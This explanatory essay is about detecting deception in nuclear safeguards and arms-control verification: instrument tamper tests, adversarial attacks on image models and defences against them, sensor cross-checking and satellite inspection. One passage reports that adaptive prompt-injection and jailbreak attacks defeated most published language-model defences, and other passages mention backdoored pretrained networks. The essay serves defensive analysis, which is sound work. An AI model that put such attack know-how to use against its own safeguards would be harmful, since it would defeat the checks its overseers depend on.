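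A neural network would make both checks harder because nobody can tell what it will do by reading its parameters. If engineers trained it on measurements of real warheads, the inspected side would also have to worry that someone might extract those measurements from the model. Vavrek and colleagues doubt that even a general-purpose computer with a normal operating system could pass certification and authentication for use around warheads. They considered using machine learning to spot anomalies in their own test but chose a simple statistic instead, partly because it may be easier to negotiate into a treaty.

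### Testing an instrument with random settings

Vavrek and colleagues wanted to check a whole instrument at once, including its hardware, firmware and software. They adapted *fuzz testing*, which programmers have used since the late 1980s to find bugs by feeding a program random input. The inspector first runs the instrument through a secret sequence of random settings while it measures a known source, and keeps the results as a reference. The inspected side then takes the instrument for certification. When the inspector gets it back, he repeats the same sequence and compares the results with the reference.

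Because counts vary by chance, two honest runs never match perfectly. The researchers compared each pair of gamma-ray spectra with

$$\chi^2/\nu=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{(p_j-p'_j)^2}{p_j+p'_j}$$

where $p_j$ is the count in channel $j$ on the reference run, $p'_j$ is the count on the repeat, and $J$ is the number of channels, 1,024 here. If only chance is at work, the result is about 1. A channel with 100 counts on one run and 110 on the other adds just $10^2/210\approx0.5$ to the sum, while 100 and 150 add $50^2/250=10$.

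The team then attacked its own detector in two ways. Both attacks used hidden code that altered the recorded counts so that a warhead missing some of its material would look complete. Neither attack changed the programs that collected and analysed the data, so hashing those programs would not have revealed it.

One attack acted only during the hour of the planned inspection. Because the random settings included the instrument's clock, about a third of the test runs fell within that hour, and 38 of 100 comparisons crossed the alarm threshold, compared with none on the untampered instrument. The other attack reacted to an unexpected total count, which random settings can also produce, and 70 of 100 comparisons crossed the threshold. In that test, the untampered instrument gave one apparent false alarm, possibly because the detector had only just started up.

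These are good results for a first demonstration, but the team set the threshold at 2 for one attack and at 4 for the other, after the detector drifted more between runs, and describes this adjustment as somewhat ad hoc. The team also ran each pair of sequences in one place within a few hours. An instrument that has spent weeks abroad will probably drift further, and a threshold high enough to allow for that drift may leave some tampering undetected. More comparisons also mean more false alarms. If each comparison had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a sequence of 100 would produce at least one about 63% of the time.

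Code that waits for a condition the test rarely or never creates is a bigger worry. The odds of triggering it follow the same formula as Oelrich's odds of catching a violation through random inspections. Each run had about a one-in-three chance of triggering the clock attack, so discovery was practically certain. If the condition came up once in 10,000 runs, 100 runs would have about a 1% chance of triggering the code. Code that acts only when it detects weapons-grade uranium or plutonium would stay inactive through any number of runs with caesium, the source in this experiment. Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated emissions tests in a similar way, with software that controlled emissions properly when it detected a test.

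Inspectors could run the test with uranium and plutonium sources instead, though this would be more trouble in the field. Vavrek and colleagues offer their method as one tool among many for making cheating too difficult or expensive, and don't claim that it makes cheating impossible.

An inspectorate could apply this idea to its AI by keeping a secret set of pictures, running them through the installed model from time to time, and comparing the answers with those of a reference copy. That should reveal a swapped model, and it might reveal an edited one if the edit happened to change the answers for any of the secret pictures. Like a hash, the test would miss a backdoor that was already in the reference copy, because both copies would give the same answers.

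### Catching a replay

A signed timestamp defeats someone who replays old files, but the camera will still sign an old picture placed in front of it. This problem is severe in a design that Baldwin and colleagues proposed for places too radioactive for a camera. The camera stays outside, and mirrors carry the image to it through a pipe several metres long. Anyone who could break into the pipe could insert a false image before it reached the sensor, and the camera would sign it.

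The Sandia team's method is to project light into the scene unpredictably and check that it appears in the picture. An old recording would contain the wrong pattern. The spots of light can be too faint for people to notice, as long as software can find them by comparing one frame with the next. A clock on the wall would not help much against old recordings, since its owner can set it to any time.

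The team tried this on a laboratory bench with an adapted safeguards camera, a path of about two metres and lights of four colours. Suppose the system picked one of the four at random for each frame. An old recording would match ten frames in a row with probability

$$\left(\tfrac14\right)^{10}\approx\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

This calculation assumes that the deceiver has to guess each colour, but someone who could observe it and add it to a false image quickly enough would not need to guess. The bench test also fell well short of a working system. The researchers could see a blue spot on a toolbox, but they had not yet automated the search for it or synchronised the lights with the camera.

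Projected light would prove that the camera has a live view of a real surface, but not that the container in view still holds fuel. It might also disrupt an AI monitoring system, since a strobe light raised the anomaly scores in Gastelum and colleagues' surveillance experiment. Software would have to remove the projected spots before the image reached the model, or the model would have to learn to ignore them. Training a model to ignore odd patches of light would be risky, because a deceiver might exploit that blind spot.

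Baldwin and colleagues mention a cheaper precaution, placing each camera in view of another. A person who walks up to one camera with a photograph then appears on another.

Inspectorates would also like to use readings from the plant operator's own instruments, which the operator could falsify. In *Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Safeguards-Relevant Activities and Spoofing*, Grimes, Otto and Wilson (2022) assumed inspectors had authenticated only some of the instruments, and used machine learning to estimate how hard it would be to hide an activity without leaving contradictions. Such estimates are a sensible way to decide which instruments to protect first. The study used example data, and the researchers listed challenges to solve before the IAEA could use the method.

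### Detectors of altered pictures

When a picture has no trustworthy signature, as with a photograph from a website, software can look for traces of an attack before the model processes it. Farley and Katinas used the Fourier transform to demonstrate such a check on their altered pictures of uranium cylinders. The transform breaks a picture into wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness to ripples only a pixel or two wide.

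It can work for the same reason the attack does, which is that tiny changes add up. Suppose an attacker alters a row of 1,000 pixels across a plain wall, raising every second pixel by one brightness level and lowering the others by one. Adding up the row with alternating plus and minus signs nearly cancels out the wall, because neighbouring pixels are almost equal, but the attacker's changes all count in the same direction and total 1,000 levels. Random camera noise of one level per pixel would typically give only about $\sqrt{1000}\approx32$. Real attacks are less regular, but many do leave an excess of fine ripples.

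Farley and Katinas present the method as a demonstration, with no published rate of missed attacks or false alarms. An attacker who knows about the check can avoid fine ripples and put the changes into broader patterns, although this leaves him fewer ways to change the picture. Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2018 that attacks confined to broad patterns can still fool image classifiers. The check would also be poorly suited to catching a pattern painted on a roof or stuck to a container, because the pattern is physically there and the camera records it like anything else.

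### Training a model on attacks

*Adversarial training* tries to fix the model itself. During training, software attacks each picture and makes the model learn the right answer for the altered version. Mathematically, it looks for the model settings $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

The inner part finds the change $\delta$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that does the most damage to the model's answer $f_\theta$ on picture $x$, whose correct label is $y$. The outer part adjusts the model to reduce that damage on average. Training becomes much slower because each step includes an attack.

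This defence has held up best, and its limits are fairly well understood. In 2024 a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another US nuclear weapons laboratory, reported results on a standard collection of small everyday pictures in ten classes. Its model classified about 94% of unaltered pictures correctly, and about 74% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 of 256 levels. The team estimated that larger models and more data would raise accuracy under attack towards 90% but no further, partly because some of the altered pictures no longer match their labels.

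At 74% accuracy, roughly one attacked picture in four still fools the model. A cheat with a copy of the model can improve those odds by testing pictures on it first and using one that works.

The training also protects the model mainly against the kind of change it was trained on. In Zhang and colleagues' radar study, training with reflectors restored nearly all the lost precision because the researchers knew reflectors would be used. The inspected side can choose a different method. A model trained to tolerate small changes to every pixel may be no better at recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

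### Randomised smoothing

Most defences come with test results. *Randomised smoothing*, which Jeremy Cohen and two colleagues put on a firm footing in 2019, comes with a proof. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to each, and has the model classify them all. The most common answer wins. If the winning answer comes up with probability $p$, no change smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

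can alter the result, whatever attack someone invents. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. $R$ is called the *certified radius*. It measures a change by squaring the change to each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root.

The formula is easy to derive for a linear classifier. Suppose the picture lies at a distance $d$ from the boundary where the label flips. Noise moves it towards or away from that boundary by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, so a share $p=\Phi(d/\sigma)$ of the noisy copies stays on the right side. Solving for $d$ gives $d=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other classifier with the same $p$ can have a closer boundary, so the formula never overstates the distance for neural networks either.

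For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, so

$$R\approx0.5\times1.28=0.64$$

with brightness running from 0 to 1. Recall the picture of 10,000 pixels in which an attacker moved each pixel by one level out of 255. That change has size $\sqrt{10{,}000}/255\approx0.39$, which lies inside the radius, so the attack is certain to fail. Two levels per pixel give 0.78, and the guarantee no longer applies.

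It also does not apply if one pixel turns from black to white, because that change has size 1. A roof patch, a row of tyres or a different wall behind a cylinder changes hundreds or thousands of pixels by large amounts, which is far outside the limit. Small changes also add up in larger pictures. Changing each of a million pixels by one brightness level gives a total size of about 3.9. Larger pictures can tolerate stronger noise, which partly makes up for this.

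The noise can hide faint objects, since at $\sigma=0.5$ it typically changes a pixel's brightness by half the full range. On a well-known collection of pictures in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues could certify the right answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of pictures. The method also needs many runs of the model, because $p$ has to be estimated. If 100 noisy copies all gave the same answer, the inspectorate could be 99.9% sure only that $p$ was at least 0.93.

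The proof shows that a model's output is stable, not that it is correct. If a model misses a container leaving a pool, smoothing may certify that it will keep missing it under every small change. The proof also takes the model as given, so it offers no protection against earlier poisoning of the training data. If someone replayed an old recording of an empty hall, the model's output could still be certified as highly stable.

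### Attackers who know the defence

Stopping existing attacks is an easy test for a defence, because the people who designed those attacks did not know about it. In an *adaptive* test, the attacker has a full description of the defence and time to design a new attack. It is prudent to assume that a state would have both.

Wendt's view that new attacks had quickly overcome most defences rests on tests of this kind. Wendt cites a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner tested ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples and defeated them all. They usually added the detector to the attack's calculation, so that the software searched for a change that fooled both the classifier and the detector. Wendt also cites Florian Tramèr and colleagues, who defeated 13 more defences in 2020. Most of the developers of those defences had already tried adaptive tests, but had not made them strong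 enough.

Many defences looked strong because they made the model's gradients vanish or change erratically. This stops attacks that follow gradients, but it doesn't remove the images that fool the model. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of nine recent defences relied on this effect, and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. As with the Swin model, a failed attack was weak evidence that the defence was strong.

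Adaptive tests can also be unrealistic in the other direction. Kegelmeyer complains that most early research gave the attacker complete knowledge of the model and the power to change any pixel, but required the change to be invisible, a combination few real attackers would face. He recommends spending 1% of a project's initial budget on writing down the adversary's goal, knowledge, capabilities, costs and strategy.

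For a camera in a spent fuel store, such a description might begin with an operator who wants one container movement to go unreported. He knows the building perfectly but knows the model only through the questions inspectors ask. He controls the lighting, layout and timetable but cannot edit a signed picture. The consequences of being caught even once would be severe, so he rehearses elsewhere and moves slowly. Testers working from this description would spend little time on invisible pixel changes and much more on moving objects around in a mock-up of the hall.

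Kegelmeyer gives a medical example of a test with a realistic attacker, one with a specific goal and a plausible means of access. Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues designed malware that could intercept scans inside a hospital's network and add a convincing lung cancer to a chosen patient's images. The best defence would probably have been to sign the images at the scanner rather than improve the software that reads them.

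Kegelmeyer also recommends that buyers insist on seeing and inspecting the training data and internals of any model they acquire, though he adds, "Good luck; tools are scarce." He says they should also reveal as little as possible about how a model reaches its answers. His example is a system that tells friendly vehicles from enemy ones. An attacker can reconstruct sensitive training pictures if the system reports a score for every class, but a user who sees only "enemy tank" doesn't know that it also gave a 20% score to a bus full of schoolchildren.

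The same dilemma applies to safeguards. Scores and highlighted regions make a reviewer more likely to notice a mistake, but they also help an operator who learns about them plan the next attempt at deception. The inspectorate can show these explanations only to its own staff, but it must then take care that its questions at the plant don't reveal them.

### Robustness since 2025, and tests on nuclear systems

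The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard catalogue of attacks on AI and ways to reduce them. An early edition concluded that the available defences lack robust assurances that they fully deal with the risks, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. The March 2025 revision still listed theoretical limits on robustness among the main difficulties.

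Defences for language models have failed under adaptive attack, as those for image classifiers did. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that make a model ignore its rules. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Software that sorts documents for nuclear analysts needs protection against prompt injection, and this study is the best available evidence on how far to trust developers' own figures for that protection.

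None of these tests used nuclear data. The public record of tests that did consists mainly of the Sandia and Idaho experiments. These are not full *red-teaming*, in which people play the adversary against a system that someone relies on.

Plans for something closer to it exist in nuclear security, the neighbouring field that protects material from theft and sabotage. *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security* (Baweja, Jain and Evans, 2025) gathers the views of 15 experts from US national laboratories for the NNSA's Office of International Nuclear Security. The paper's first priority is testing methods for particular uses, such as analysing video and detecting intruders at a fence, and its second is realistic scenarios. It also proposes a shared testbed where engineers could evaluate AI systems and the risk that an adversary might exploit them.

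One of the experts had already led an evaluation of commercial video software against simulated intrusions at a protected perimeter. Baweja and colleagues give no scores from it, but they report the expert's warning that comparing products on true and false detections takes a careful method. Simulated intruders who climb a fence are a useful start, but a red-team test needs intruders who know which software is in use and choose their clothes, route and weather to evade it.

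The experts suggested measuring success by fewer staff hours, faster response, lower training costs and fewer false alarms. These measures are less promising for assessing deception, because a system could improve on all of them while becoming easier to deceive, for example if its users raised the alarm threshold. An office that wants to know about deception would also have to measure the rate of missed detections when a capable team is trying to cause them.

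Neither Euratom nor the IAEA has published an adaptive test of an AI tool in use. They may have run some privately, and there is good reason to keep the details secret, because a list of successful deceptions would help people trying to evade monitoring. But an inspectorate could publish how many teams tried, how much access they had and how often they succeeded, without describing their methods.

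## Whether cross-checking many sources makes deception too costly

Signatures and hardened models protect one source of data at a time. With cross-checking, an operator who removes a fuel container and replays old footage of an undisturbed pool also has to account for the radiation the container gives off as it leaves, the lorry at the gate and the declared stock. How much harder this makes deception depends mainly on whether one weakness can compromise several sources at once.

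### Readings that have to agree

*Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (Yılmaz, Hou and Hero, 2016) simulates a uranium enrichment plant that supplies reactor customers but, in about one shipment in five, also secretly makes a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium. Inspectors see only the number of days between shipments and the plant's average power use. Both vary a lot even in honest business, because customers order different enrichment levels and delivery speeds. A shipment can take anywhere from 17 to 53 days. The cheating plant runs at slightly higher power so that no shipment is conspicuously late.

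But time and power are connected. If $y$ is the number of days and $z$ the average power, the total enrichment work is

$$e=y\times z$$

and each kind of order needs a nearly fixed amount of it. The smallest order takes about 3.43 units, and this typically varies by 0.03. The secret kilogram adds about 0.19 units, more than six times the usual variation. A delay of a day or two could have many causes, but an amount of work that matches no customer's order is hard to explain.

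The method keeps a running score, so that small signs add up over many shipments:

$$S_t=\max\left\{0,\ S_{t-1}+\log\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\right\}$$

Here $f_0(x_t)$ is the likelihood of shipment $x_t$ if the plant is honest, and $f_1(x_t)$ is its likelihood if the plant is cheating. The score falls towards zero after honest shipments and rises after suspicious ones, triggering an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Over 1,000 simulated trials, only this method caught the diversion without a long delay. The other three methods tested looked at time and power separately.

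Yılmaz and colleagues assume in their simulation that the power readings are true. An operator who controls the electricity meter could report whatever figure the multiplication requires. They mention that inspectors might instead estimate power from outside, for example from smoke, which would be less precise but harder to fake. They also assume a training period with no cheating. If a plant had diverted uranium from the start, the model would be trained to treat the extra work as normal.

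### Physics inside the model

The US national laboratories call AI *domain-aware* if it combines data with expert knowledge, such as equations, simulations or the steps needed to make a weapon. Borders and colleagues report that adding such knowledge greatly improved models' performance on noisy nuclear data.

Checking whether readings are physically consistent with each other can also help against deception. Suppose a tank has a floor of one square metre and holds liquid that weighs 1.2 tonnes per cubic metre. At a depth of two metres, the liquid weighs 2.4 tonnes. Someone removes a quarter of it and freezes the depth reading at two metres, while the scale correctly reads 1.8 tonnes. Both readings are normal for this tank, so a model that learned only the normal range of each would accept them. A model that uses the liquid's density would reject them, because two metres of the liquid should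 weigh 2.4 tonnes.

Designers can build this kind of knowledge into the network. One design at the workshop was for signals with *harmonics*, which are multiples of a base frequency, like the overtones of a machine's hum. An ordinary network layer connects every input to every unit, but this one connects each base frequency only to its own harmonics. A forged signal that had the right base frequency but lacked the harmonics would presumably fail. However, the researchers designed the network to cope with noise and did not test it against forged signals.

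Developers can also use physics to generate training data. NNSA reported that the Los Alamos network trained on synthetic spectra accurately detected materials in real data, even when the materials or weather conditions were absent from its training.

Physical knowledge is a limited defence because the deceiver can look it up too. Anyone who controls both the depth gauge and the scale can calculate readings that agree. So a physical model mostly increases the number of instruments a deceiver has to control, and it helps most when the inspectorate has secured at least one of them. Borders and colleagues also warn that simulated training data cannot include every possible route to a weapon.

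Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory leads a project, begun in 2018 with four other laboratories, that combines physical signs of weapons work with signs of the business and human activity that supports it. For example, a company that buys specialised pumps, hires engineers and uses more electricity leaves traces in three places, even if none is suspicious on its own. The project uses existing testbeds where researchers know what happened, partly because ordinary sources such as construction equipment can produce confusing seismic patterns. Its description lists adversarial scenarios, in which someone obscures the data, as future work.

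Allison and Herzog note that intelligence agencies already search trade, financial and shipping records for illicit purchases. But they expect proliferators to leave fewer traces to compare. Computer simulation can replace some visible testing, and 3D printing may reduce the need for conspicuous factories. The final assembly of a weapon can take place in a small laboratory. Cross-checking is therefore more promising for detecting the production of nuclear material than for detecting the last steps in building a bomb.

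### One weakness behind several sensors

Suppose a camera, a radiation monitor and a satellite watch the same fuel store, and a deceiver has a 0.2 chance of fooling each. If the three are independent, the chance of fooling all of them is

$$0.2^3=0.008$$

or one in 125. Now add a 10% chance that some shared weakness lets the deceiver fool all three together. The total becomes

$$0.1+0.9\times0.008\approx0.107$$

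which is about 13 times higher. Seven more sensors of the same quality would barely help, because the total could never fall below 0.1. Halving the shared weakness to 5% would bring it down to about 0.058 with the original three.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors investigate when any one sensor raises an alarm. If they wait until two of the three agree, the deceiver only has to fool two, and the chance of that is 0.104 even with no shared weakness. Inspectorates may still prefer to wait, because waiting reduces false alarms. If each sensor has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given month, acting on any single alarm gives about a 14% chance of a needless investigation that month, while waiting for two gives a 0.7% chance. Missile-warning systems also look for confirmation from a second kind of sensor, since a false alarm there could start a war.

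Shared weaknesses are easy to overlook when the equipment looks varied. Three models may process different kinds of images but all start from the same public training set, or the same pretrained network with a hidden backdoor. Even models that different people trained separately can make the same mistakes, which is why attacks developed on a substitute model often work on the real one.

One supplier may provide the cameras, the radiation monitors and the software that combines their data, so an intruder at that company could reach all of them. The site operator could also shut off the camera and the radiation monitor together during a single "maintenance outage". The operator doesn't control satellites, but their orbits are predictable, so someone on the ground can wait until all of them are out of sight.

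A shared weakness can also lead to a false accusation. Suppose the odds that a plant is diverting material start at 1 to 1,000, and three sensors each report something ten times likelier under diversion than under honest operation. If the reports are independent, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{1000}\times10\times10\times10=1$$

so diversion is now as likely as not. If all three readings came through one faulty data line, they are worth only one reading, and the odds are 1 to 100.

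Software can avoid this mistake if its designers specify what the sources have in common. A *Bayesian network* maps which causes affect which observations, and the data line can be one of the causes. Borders and colleagues say that research for NNSA found combining sources in a structure like this more promising than pooling all the data and hoping a pattern emerges. But the map can't include a shared weakness that nobody has thought of, and a clever deceiver will look for one.

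### Satellites in place of visits

Cross-checking is central to the plan in *Inspections without Inspectors*, which Morić and Korda wrote in November 2025, before New START expired. The plan is meant to keep the treaty's limits without anybody visiting a base. Russia and the United States would resume exchanging data, and each would help the other's satellites check it, which Morić and Korda call *cooperative technical means*.

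The inspecting side would choose a missile silo and a time window, and the inspected side would open the silo door while a satellite passed over. To show how many warheads a missile carries, the inspected side would remove its nose cone and expose the *re-entry vehicles*, the cone-shaped bodies that hold the warheads. A satellite could count these but could not tell real warheads from decoys. The count would therefore be a maximum, which is still useful for checking compliance with a limit.

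AI would have a larger role at air bases. Radar satellites can see through cloud and darkness, and software would find, classify and count the bombers in their images. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a sharper optical satellite to read the code painted on each aircraft, then check the codes against the declared list. A decoy bomber would have to look like a real one in both radar and optical images, and carry a code that did not also appear on another aircraft.

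For warhead stores, software would instead compare the radar signals from two passes, which can reveal tiny changes in the ground, including vehicle tracks that an ordinary picture doesn't show. The inspected side could cover access roads with compacted sand or lay heavy chains across them, so that a passing lorry would visibly disturb the sand or chains. AI would alert analysts to unusual changes. Morić and Korda also suggest cameras, door sensors and inspection drones, but the host would supply these, which would bring back the problem of a single site operator.

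Even with full cooperation, image quality limits what satellite pictures can show. In one commercial picture of a submarine with open hatches, the bumps inside the tubes could be missile canisters or protective seals. A classified picture that President Trump posted in 2019 showed that US government satellites could resolve details of about 10 cm, roughly three times finer than in most good commercial images. Someone could still put an inflatable dummy in a silo, or a cover that makes a loaded silo look empty. The proposed remedies are lights inside silos, distinctive colours on missiles and radar reflectors in empty silos.

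Morić and Korda are not entirely consistent about how well their proposed system would work. They write that it could provide the same mutual transparency as New START's verification, but their more modest statements are easier to defend. They also write that the system would at first be less likely to detect violations than one with inspectors, and that nobody could confirm remotely that a re-entry vehicle holds nuclear material.

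### Surprise requests and bans on concealment

Random selection made cheating risky under New START's inspections. Unpredictable display requests would do the same for satellite checks, because a deception would have to be ready at every silo at all times. A painted pattern that fools AI only from certain heights and angles would also be of little use if the monitoring side chose the satellite and the time.

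Under New START, Russia had an hour to lock down a base after the United States announced an inspection, and US inspectors saw that this was often long enough to drive mobile launchers out. Silos can't be moved, and a Sandia study from 2000 estimated that loading one type of large Russian missile into its silo took about 12 hours. Satellites that pass over more often than every 12 hours should catch some of that work.

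*Verification Without a Treaty*, by Patton and Podvig, describes how a state could offer surprise checks of its own missile silos without an inspecting side to choose them. For example, a state that promises to keep no more than 100 missiles in 300 silos would make a secret list of 200 empty silos. It would then publish a hash of each entry, which commits the state to the list without revealing it. Each entry has to include a secret random number, or anyone could hash all 300 silo names and identify the empty ones. Every six months, a public source of random numbers, such as an international lottery, would determine which entries to check. The state would then reveal the chosen silos and open them for commercial satellites to image.

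If the state had 150 missiles, at least 50 of the 200 entries would be false, assuming no silo appeared twice. Each draw would then have a 25% chance of picking a loaded silo. To avoid that risk, the state would have to empty 50 silos before every demonstration and refill them afterwards, carrying out 100 operations every six months in view of satellites. Patton and Podvig think a day's notice is too short to remove a missile from the chosen silo, but they also estimate that removing the warhead section would take at least several hours and removing the missile several more. Shorter notice or a close watch on the silo would therefore be safer.

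Bans on concealment make hiding itself a violation. Article X of New START protected national technical means from interference and also prohibited concealment that impeded verification, with exceptions for normal cover at missile bases and for weather shelters. Similar rules date back to the first US-Soviet arms control agreements of 1972. Under such a rule, a government that sees a new canopy where it used to see bombers can object to the canopy without proving what is underneath.

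The formal bans on interference ended with New START, as The Aerospace Corporation's *Noninterference with National Technical Means* had warned. The treaty no longer stops either country from jamming or blinding the other's monitoring satellites, or from hiding its missiles and bombers. Both can still choose to hold back, and other international law still applies to attacks on satellites. But a pattern on a bomber's wings that made software miscount it would arguably have broken the treaty's concealment rule, and the other side can no longer object under New START. Restoring that rule is one of the first steps in Morić and Korda's plan.

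### Objections and replies

The plan fails if either side declines to open its silos. Morić and Korda answer that cooperation would be politically easy because no foreign inspectors would enter a base, the host would control what it displayed, and an informal arrangement would not need ratification. They point to SALT II, a 1979 agreement that the US Senate never ratified but that both countries observed until 1986, relying on satellites and other intelligence. It's a fair precedent for counting launchers, but warheads are much harder to see. Russia's offer to keep New START's limits for another year also left out verification, so it may not want to cooperate even on these terms.

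A second difficulty is the shortage of examples of cheating. This affects software that has to recognise suspicious traffic at a warhead store much more than software that counts bombers, since pictures of bombers are plentiful. Morić and Korda would look for inconsistencies over a long period, such as far more "maintenance" at silos than usual, rather than rely on recognising a single act of deception. The laboratories' answer is to build domain knowledge into the models, and the workshop concluded that models without it would produce "spectacular failures in the wild". That is a good reason to use domain knowledge, but it doesn't show that models with it can catch a capable cheat.

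Openness creates a problem for both sides, because details of what the monitors can see help an evader, and the data that prove compliance may reveal military secrets. Daley, writing about agreements to monitor AI training, describes how this can become a self-reinforcing cycle. A state that fears spying releases less data, which raises doubts about its compliance and leads the other side to ask for more access. Better AI makes the fear more reasonable, because it can extract more from the same data, including data stored years earlier. Combining sources to check compliance has the same drawback, since intelligence agencies also work out secrets this way.

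Morić and Korda reply that physics limits what a satellite can observe from hundreds of kilometres away, and that the parties could keep the time of each display secret and the window short. Patton and Podvig's procedure can be completely public because its security depends on a random draw. Neither reply covers the AI model, whose weaknesses an evader could study if its details became known.

Finally, an accused state can dispute the finding. Suppose software counts 12 bombers at a base where Russia declared 10. Russia could say that the software counted two painted silhouettes, or that somebody tampered with the image. If the picture came from a secret US satellite, Washington might refuse to release it. Patton and Podvig say that disputes are particularly hard to resolve when the accuser won't disclose the basis for its accusation. Evidence from the accused can also be challenged. In January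 2019 Russia showed foreign military attachés a missile that the United States said violated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but the United States did not accept the display as proof of compliance.

Morić and Korda mainly recommend commercial images, because a government can show them to the other side and to the public without exposing its own satellites. They also want a joint commission, like the one under New START, where the parties could ask questions before making accusations. This approach should work well for bombers, because the software only has to flag an image, and anyone can then count the aircraft in it.

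It would work less well for a finding that combines slight ground movement, an odd shipping record and a rise in electricity use, since no single picture shows the violation. With a model that has physical knowledge built in, the accuser can at least put a specific claim to the other side, such as that a plant did more enrichment work than its orders required. A bare suspicion score from pooled data would be much easier to dismiss.

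Even then, governments may disagree about how much the other evidence counts. During the debate over a complete nuclear test ban, experts knew that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. As Daley recounts, opponents of the ban argued that any such possibility was unacceptable, while supporters emphasized how difficult it would be to hide a test this way and the risk of being caught. How well the method would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction, containment and the other traces a cheat would leave.

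## How the human-machine team is meant to work

If an inspector opens only the surveillance images that software has flagged, they can't catch an event that a deceiver has hidden from the software. Somebody therefore also has to look at images the software cleared, which uses up part of the time the software saved.

### From the camera to the reviewer's screen

At a power station with CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, the operator moves spent fuel from a cooling pool to dry storage in heavy containers called casks. IAEA cameras photograph the route and send the pictures to the agency. Twelve cameras each taking a picture every five minutes would produce about 100,000 pictures in a month. Thomas, Passerini and colleagues (2021) report in *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* that inspectors at some facilities spend several working days reviewing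 a month of video.

The IAEA's earlier review software could detect changed scenes, black images and missing footage, according to the symposium paper *Using deep machine learning to conduct object-based identification and motion detection*. Such checks might reveal a covered lens or an unplugged camera. Inspectors still had to find most relevant events by eye, which was slow and prone to error.

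A newer program plays footage from several cameras in sync, so that a reviewer can follow a cask from one area to the next. Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021) explain in *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* that it also detects motion, shows technical data about the cameras, saves unfinished reviews and produces a report.

AI adds a way to search for particular objects. Thomas, Passerini and colleagues trained a network to find casks and tested it on 475 pictures, where it reached a mean average precision of 92.9%. Mean average precision combines recall (the share of real casks that the model reports) with precision (the share of its reports that are real) across different alarm thresholds, so the score doesn't mean that the network found 92.9% of the casks. The team drew the test pictures at random from a collection that covered 23 cameras at five facilities, so the score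 probably reflects performance on mostly familiar views.

The IAEA and its partners also trained a network to recognise when a cask enters or leaves a pool, because a cask standing in a hall may mean nothing. Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021) report early success with this in *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*. They noticed that inspectors might have to wait a long time for the models to run, so they proposed processing the pictures as they arrived at headquarters.

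By 2024 the agency had developed a system that works this way for CANDU stations. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes servers that analyse the incoming pictures and mark events in NGSR for the inspector to interpret. In tests, the system was far more accurate than the usual motion detector. It can also fill in a report template with a list of predefined activities. This saves time, but if the AI misses an event, the list gives the inspector no sign that anything is missing.

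According to the Joint Research Centre, Euratom's inspectors train the models in their own tool quickly on limited data, then test them at length. *AI/ML Applications for Nuclear Material and Control at SNL* (Shoman, 2024) reports that Sandia has also given the IAEA an anomaly detector. Using AI to spot faulty surveillance equipment is still a proposal from the IAEA's 2025 workshop.

### From a flag to a conclusion

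When the AI flags a cask leaving the pool, the inspector can watch the other cameras' footage from the same minutes and check whether the operator declared a transfer. If a camera lost its picture during that time, a technical specialist can examine the equipment. These checks should resolve most flags as either declared movements or false alarms.

If the movement remains unexplained, the agency normally asks the state first. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), if inconsistencies add up to something significant, the agency can request more information or repeat its verification, sometimes with a process line shut down while inspectors recount the stock. It can also request a special inspection, with more access than it normally has.

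The IAEA's secretariat draws the safeguards conclusion, and the member states on the Board of Governors decide whether a state has broken its obligations. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told NDTV in *'Nuclear Plants Were Hacked, Working To Prevent It'* that the agency would never do anything without "the critical eye of our experts". That assurance covers what people decide about images the AI flags, but not the images it clears.

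### The inspector's assistant

During a site visit, an inspector may have to check seals and take notes in protective clothing, under time pressure and in a foreign language. Sandia is developing an AI assistant called Inspecta for this work. In *Inspecta Technical Report*, Smartt, Elliott and colleagues say it should support or automate mundane, hazardous or error-prone tasks.

The prototype runs models on the device itself to read printed characters, recognise and produce speech, and look up information. It also has a robotic version. Sandia's demonstrations have concentrated on checking seals. Shoman and colleagues report in *Machine learning at the edge to improve in-field safeguards inspections* that all this has worked only at laboratory scale.

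An assistant that reads a seal's number and finds it on the inspector's list could save her from copying errors. But a seal can have the correct number and still have been opened, and being told the number matches might lead her to examine the wire less closely. She could guard against this by recording the seal's condition before she hears the assistant's answer.

### What a filter does to 100,000 images

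Suppose a month's batch contains 100,000 images, and ten of them show a diversion of nuclear material. The AI flags 95% of images that show diversion and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. On average, the batch divides like this:

| | AI flags | AI clears |
|---|---|---|
| Images showing diversion | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary images | 2,000 | 97,990 |

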